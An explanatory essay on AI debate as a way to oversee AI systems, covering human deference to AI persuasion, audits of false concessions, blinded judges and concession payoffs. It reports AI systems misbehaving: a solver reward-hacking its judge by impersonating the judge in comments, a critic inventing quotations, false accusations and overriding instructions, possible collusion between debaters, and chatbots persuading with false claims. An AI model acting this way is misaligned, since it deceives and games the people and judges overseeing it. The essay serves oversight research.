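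Hearing more facts can be a good reason to change one's mind, but true and false claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim added a little persuasion, whether more claims raised the chance that one would appeal, or whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If people were judging by the number of claims, the AI seemed better prepared than it was. A debate opponent could challenge false claims, but would rarely have room to answer 37 of them.

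The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would not help a judge who rules immediately after reading the debate.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating deference from argument. They gave people difficult questions with two possible answers, then let them either talk to an AI assistant or see only a hint naming the answer it recommended. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints. A hint contains no reasons and hardly any text, so people who follow one are mostly deferring, and the additional effect of a conversation must come largely from what the AI says or how it says it.

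An assistant's reasons did not have to be good to persuade people. When people never learned the right answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they saw the right answer after each question, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. In another experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Trust in AI may explain some of that gap, but the AI advisers may also have argued better.

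### Changing the label and keeping the argument

Researchers can measure the effect of the source alone by keeping the messages the same and changing who people think wrote them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. They told some participants it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the researchers detected no difference between the two descriptions.

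People were therefore not yielding just because the arguments came from an AI. But "AI" and "expert" both suggest competence, so the experiment cannot show whether presumed ability matters.

Written messages gave a similar result. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that nearly 95% of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but the label changed the average response by only 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

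Showing people what a chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect on its persuasiveness than labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with an AI label. Almost everyone already knew it was an AI, so the label added little. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its goal of persuading them and its order to hide that goal, the shift dropped to 6.3 points.

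The same chatbot became about half as persuasive once people knew its motive. They also reported arguing against it more in their heads, which suggests that they scrutinised its reasons more closely. Judges in a debate usually know that both sides want to win, so they may already have some of this protection, which someone asking an ordinary assistant for advice may lack.

### Why people sometimes trust algorithms too little

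Research on simpler algorithms is mixed on whether people trust machines too much. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when the human alternative was worse, a pattern psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, this happened even in a task where human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm.

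Logg and colleagues described the opposite pattern in 2019: algorithm appreciation, in which people often rely more on advice from an algorithm than from other people. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their answer 31% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from other people. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose the algorithm's recommendation over a person's 66% of the time, although the researchers had told them that both were equally accurate on average.

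These recommendations came without a persuasive argument, so presumed ability is a better explanation here than in the chatbot trials. Together with the label experiments, this suggests that people rely on who is speaking mainly when they have little else to judge by. A judge who can't follow a technical debate may be in much the same position, even if the debaters provide many arguments.

Whether people trust an algorithm depends partly on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task did not need tailoring to an individual, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a modest average aversion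 to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across two decades of experiments, but almost none in the most recent years.

People also seem to start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply when it fails. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on AI assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A judge is likely to trust the AI too much in a debate over a difficult technical question, because the AI appears more capable than the judge, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's personal needs, and the judge may never learn which verdicts were wrong.

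People can quickly become less willing to defer to an AI after catching it in an error. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, some people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They chose Claude's answer 72.6% of the time before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Over the whole quiz, Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers, so people were becoming more selective rather than rejecting everything it said.

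## Protocols that guard against unwarranted concession

Continuing some debates after one side has conceded is the most direct way to find out how often debaters give up points they could have held. Developers of game-playing programs already have their programs play on after some resignations. Programs that learn by playing against themselves resign hopeless games to save computing time, but a mistaken resignation trains the program to treat a good position as lost.

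### How game programs audit their resignations

Norelli and Panconesi (2021) report in *OLIVAW* that AlphaGo Zero, a version of Google DeepMind's Go program that learned without studying human games, always played 10% of its training games to the end. Their own program, also called OLIVAW, plays the board game Othello and closely follows AlphaGo Zero's design. It scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) and resigns when its score falls below a threshold.

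To set the resignation threshold, OLIVAW plays a share of its games to the end even when they look lost. For any threshold, these games show when the program would have resigned and whether the side that would have resigned went on to win. Suppose a threshold of −0.8 would have ended 400 of the games early, and the side that would have resigned won 32 of them (8%). A threshold of −0.9 would have ended 300, and that side won 12 (4%). OLIVAW's target is less than 5%, so it would use −0.9.

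Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses a stricter version. His chess program selects 20% of its games at the start and never resigns them. He counts a resignation as false if the resigning side would have won or drawn. The program adopts a resignation threshold only after at least 100 games have tested it, and only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-resignation rate is 2.5% or less. It can make the threshold stricter immediately but relaxes it in small steps. The program's evaluations change as it learns, so Braun keeps measuring throughout training. Even so, the measured rate sometimes exceeded 2.5%.

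Showing that false resignations are this rare takes a lot of games. If n games contain no false resignations at all, the exact upper limit on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 games this is 2.95%, and it takes 119 to get below 2.5%.

Resigning can also leave a program with too little practice at finishing games. An early version of OLIVAW lost a series to the Italian champion, Alessandro Di Mattei, and analysis showed it had lost winning positions in the last few moves. Norelli and Panconesi then made it play all its training games to the end, and a later version beat him 4–0. That version had also trained for longer, so the change may explain only part of the improvement. An AI debater whose opponents usually concede would also get little practice at answering late objections, and could be weaker at this than its record suggests.

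### An audit for debates

Organisers could audit debates in much the same way. Suppose that they run 400 debates and 120 end in a concession. They choose 36 of the 120 at random and continue them from the point where the debater gave up. In 6 of the 36, the side that had conceded now wins. The estimated false-concession rate is

6 / 36 ≈ 17%,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 32%.

If the other 84 concessions are similar, about 14 of them were also false, which makes 20 in all. That is 17% of the concessions but 5% of the debates, so an organiser who promises to keep false concessions "below 5%" has to say whether that means 5% of concessions or of debates. The interval is also wide, and narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 210 continued debates, more than the number of concessions in this example.

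The debater who conceded is a poor choice to continue the debate. Someone who has decided that the position is lost may argue badly, and auditors would then mistake low effort for proof that the concession was right. A fresh debater should take over, and neither that debater nor the judge should know that anyone conceded. The replacement should be about as capable as the original, because a much stronger one might successfully defend positions that the original could not. When the debaters are AIs, a second copy of the same model is a natural choice, but it may try to concede at the same point, so the rules have to require it to continue.

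A reversed verdict doesn't always mean that the debater gave up a correct answer. Suppose all 36 debaters were right to concede, but judges pick the wrong side 15% of the time. The audit would then produce 5.4 reversals on average, about as many as in the example. Organisers can distinguish judge errors from unwarranted concessions only on questions with known answers. They could mix such questions in with the real ones, although settled questions may be easier than those that debate is meant for.

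The audit also does not show why a debater conceded unless organisers vary what they tell debaters about the opponent's strength. They should then compare false concessions per debate rather than per concession, because the description may change how many debaters concede.

Continuing debates after a concession will not catch judges who give in, because they do so without announcing it. To audit judges, organisers could send a random sample of verdicts to a second judge who has more time and must check the decisive claim. Nobody appears to have published either kind of audit for AI debates.

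### Hiding who is speaking

One way to prevent deference, rather than just measure it with an audit, is to hide the information that triggers it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests this in discussions between copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, read another copy's answer and then answered again. The prompt normally labelled one earlier answer as the model's own and the other as a peer's. The researchers removed these labels in the anonymous version.

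Their mathematical model shows how labels can matter even when the arguments stay the same. In it, an AI starts with some weight on each possible answer. When it rereads the two answers, it adds w₁ to the weight on its own and w₂ to the weight on its peer's. It then chooses an answer with probability proportional to that answer's total weight.

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on its peer's. Adding w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5 gives totals of 7 and 9, so the model switches 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time, even though it initially favoured its own answer. If the labels are removed and w₁ and w₂ are both 1, the totals are 7 and 5, and the model switches 42% of the time.

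The largest effect was for Qwen-32B on medical exam questions. When it disagreed with its peer, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without them. Hiding the labels made it 64.3% less likely to drop a right answer after reading a wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a right one. This difference suggests that hiding the labels did more than make the model less likely to change its answer, which would probably have lowered both rates by similar amounts. Across five models and four tests, the labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases and towards their own in the other two.

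This is good evidence that models defer to their peers, but it does not test presumed strength. The labels didn't indicate that the peer was stronger, and the peer in these tests was a copy of the same model. The method doesn't transfer directly to a judged debate, because debaters have to know which side they are on. Organisers can still hide the opponent's name, size and record. That should remove the effect that invented track records had on models in other experiments, though nobody seems to have tested this with debaters who are trying to win.

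A protocol can hide both sides' identities from the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements, which have no writing style that could reveal who chose them. When the source was hidden, the models did not favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. These judges favoured themselves rather than a stronger party, but the experiment shows that a label alone can change a verdict.

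Organisers may also want proof that a judge was blind. In the protocol from *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), each AI judge locks in its scores cryptographically before anyone reveals which model wrote which answer. In a test with seven judges and 58 questions, revealing the identities shifted the scores by amounts that depended on the content. A judge could still recognise a model from its writing style. In a debate between a person and an AI, the speed and length of the AI's replies would usually identify it, so organisers would have to delay the replies and limit their length.

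Blinding the judge has a drawback when the hidden information is useful, because a judge can't defer to an honest expert without knowing who the expert is. The drawback is small when two copies of one model argue for opposite answers.

### Making the judge think first

Another approach leaves the AI's identity visible but interrupts the judge's tendency to accept what it says. Psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing. They came from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for instance, may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A debate protocol could require the judge to write down an answer and a confidence level before reading either side, and later explain what changed.

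Some experiments support this, though they tested advice rather than debate. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding an AI's recommendation until people have committed to their own view reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the recommendation does, at least in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking.

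The experiments by Carro and colleagues also suggest that recording a view first offers limited protection. Participants chose an answer before hearing from any AI, yet many of those who started with the right answer in consultancy still abandoned it. No group skipped the first choice, so it is unclear whether more would have done so without it. Recording a view can also make a judge cling to a wrong answer. And on a question far beyond the judge's knowledge, the honest first entry is 50-50, so the judge has no initial position to defend.

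Making the judge look for faults may help more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. People often found the most effective methods the most frustrating or cumbersome. A judge who has to look for faults hundreds of times may start doing it without thinking.

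### Making the judge check something

A stricter rule would require the judge to check at least one claim before ruling. The judge would name the claim that decides the debate, test it without relying on either side's account, and record the result. In the vacation debate, this could mean looking up how long the expedited passport service takes and counting the days until departure.

Whether this helps depends on how hard the claim is to check. In five studies with 731 people in total, also described in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance on an AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This supports protocols that narrow a debate to a small claim, as in the example of counting primes. A rule that requires checking will do little good if the last claim in dispute is still as hard as the original question.

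The judge has to choose well which claim to test. Many of the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues studied worked through the proposer's own examples and never tested the case that mattered. The opponent could choose the claim instead, or the organisers could pick one at random, though a random choice is likely to miss a single false step in a long argument.

Telling a judge to be suspicious is not enough, since this helped one judge and hurt another. The organisers should check what the judge tested, and compare its record on right and wrong answers to make sure it hasn't just become harder to convince.

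### Reasons, commitments and matched opponents

Other safeguards are plausible, but there is little or no evidence that they reduce deference in a debate. The simplest is to require a debater to justify every concession by naming the reply it expects and explaining why that reply would succeed. "The AI has probably thought of this" would not count. Before resigning in the ten-day version of the vacation debate, Alice would have to write that Bob will bring up a passport service that takes two weeks. She would then have a good chance of noticing that two weeks is too long.

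A written reason also gives someone else a specific claim to check, but it is less reliable as evidence of why the debater gave up. Batra and colleagues found that models had often in effect switched answers before they wrote any reasoning, so a model that defers could easily make up a plausible reason afterwards. Organisers should therefore check whether the reason itself is correct.

Precommitment requires debaters to fix their answers or arguments before the exchange starts. The main early evidence for it comes from a handwritten-digit game that Irving and colleagues used in 2018. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%. The honest side won more often when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Making a liar commit to an answer can therefore help a judge, but the game didn't test deference, because the programs had no beliefs about each other's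 reputation.

The commitment should cover objections as well as answers, so that it protects an honest debater. Alice could list her objections to Bali before she learns that her opponent is Bob, and the organisers would then put each one to him even if she no longer wanted to press it. The drawback is that the debate will spend time on some bad objections. Fixing the answers has a different drawback, because a debater who discovers its answer is wrong must keep defending it.

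Irving and colleagues wanted matched debaters, which also offer some protection, provided that the designers tell each debater that it faces a copy of itself. Each debater then has no reason to assume that its opponent is stronger. However, two copies can share a blind spot, so the critic may miss the same flaw that the proposer missed.

Debates can also be lopsided when both sides are equally able. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, describes debates in which the same model played both solver and critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver would have been right to expect to lose even when its answer was correct.

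Several judges voting independently can keep one credulous judge from deciding the outcome. As the experiments on judging panels showed, the votes should come before any discussion. More votes help less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. The formula for the number of independent voters, extended from three judges to k, is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Eight judges whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges. In the 2026 training experiment, the researchers polled the same AI judge eight times on each answer and averaged the votes. This gave a smoother reward, but a model trained without a critic still learned to fool the judge. If a judge tends to trust confident writing, most of its eight votes will share that bias.

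### Whether to reward a concession

In the 2018 design, a debater gains nothing by conceding. Some alignment researchers have considered rewarding a debater that admits defeat, so that the payoffs no longer sum to zero. The argument for this assumes that the judge can be misled. If every argument has a plausible but false reply, the side that has lost on the merits can always add another, and whoever speaks last has an advantage. A debater facing certain defeat would rather try a false reply than be honest, and a reward for conceding gives it a reason to stop.

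Defenders of zero-sum payoffs answer that a beaten debater may refuse to concede but will not necessarily win. If someone can expose every false reply before the debate ends, the honest side eventually makes a point with no good answer, so honesty is the best strategy even without any added reward. The disagreement is therefore largely about judges and time limits, because a beaten debater benefits from refusing to concede if debates often end before anyone can expose the last false reply.

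The reward for conceding can also encourage premature concession. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and a concession scores 0.3. A debater should then concede whenever it estimates its chance of winning at below 30%. If its real chance is 50% but it estimates 20% because the opponent seems so strong, it will concede a point it would have won half the time, whereas without the reward it would keep arguing because it has nothing to lose. An honest debater who expects a misleading reply may also take the 0.3 and leave a lie unchallenged.

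Collusion is a further danger. If the winner still gets 1 when the other side concedes, the two debaters receive 1.3 in total, compared with 1 if they finish the debate. Two copies of one model that take turns conceding would average 0.65 each, compared with 0.5 if they finished every debate. They could learn to take turns conceding regardless of which answer was right.

Designers can remove the joint gain by deducting the conceder's reward from the winner's, so that the winner would get 0.7 after a concession. The two rewards again add up to 1, so the pair has nothing to gain by conceding on purpose. A debater that underestimates its chances will still concede too soon. To discourage that, organisers could withhold the conceder's reward when an audit shows that the debater gave up a correct answer. This works only on questions with known answers, and debaters must not be able to recognise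 those questions.

There is little evidence about how such payoffs work in practice. The 2026 training experiment included preliminary runs that allowed draws, a milder option than conceding. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. The paper gives few details about them, so this is only weak evidence against rewarding debaters for stopping.

### What training on debate did

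The main runs in the 2026 experiment are the best evidence so far on how zero-sum training affects concessions. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. A comparison run trained the solver alone against the same judge.

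Training with a critic reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's mistakes to raise its reward. The solver trained alone began to use authoritative language and insert comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating the solver's steps. This closely resembles deference, although the judge may just have been tricked. With a critic present, these behaviours did not appear late in training, and the judge kept reasoning through the solution step by step.

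The gain in accuracy was smaller. The solver peaked at 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it, while a solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. In some runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction, and it learned to nitpick the wording of problems instead. Zero-sum training therefore seems to suppress outright concessions, including honest ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the early concessions were mistakes, or test what happens when a debater believes its opponent is stronger.

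Judges remain the weak point. The researchers warn that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic learned to invent quotations from the solver, falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, even though the solver also used capitals and accusations. The paper also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

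The restriction that worked was a limit on the length of critiques, which the researchers tested at up to 150 words. It stopped the critic from winning just by writing more, but it can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Under a tight limit, a critic that overestimates the solver is also more likely to drop a winning objection, and the transcript will not show that the critic had one.
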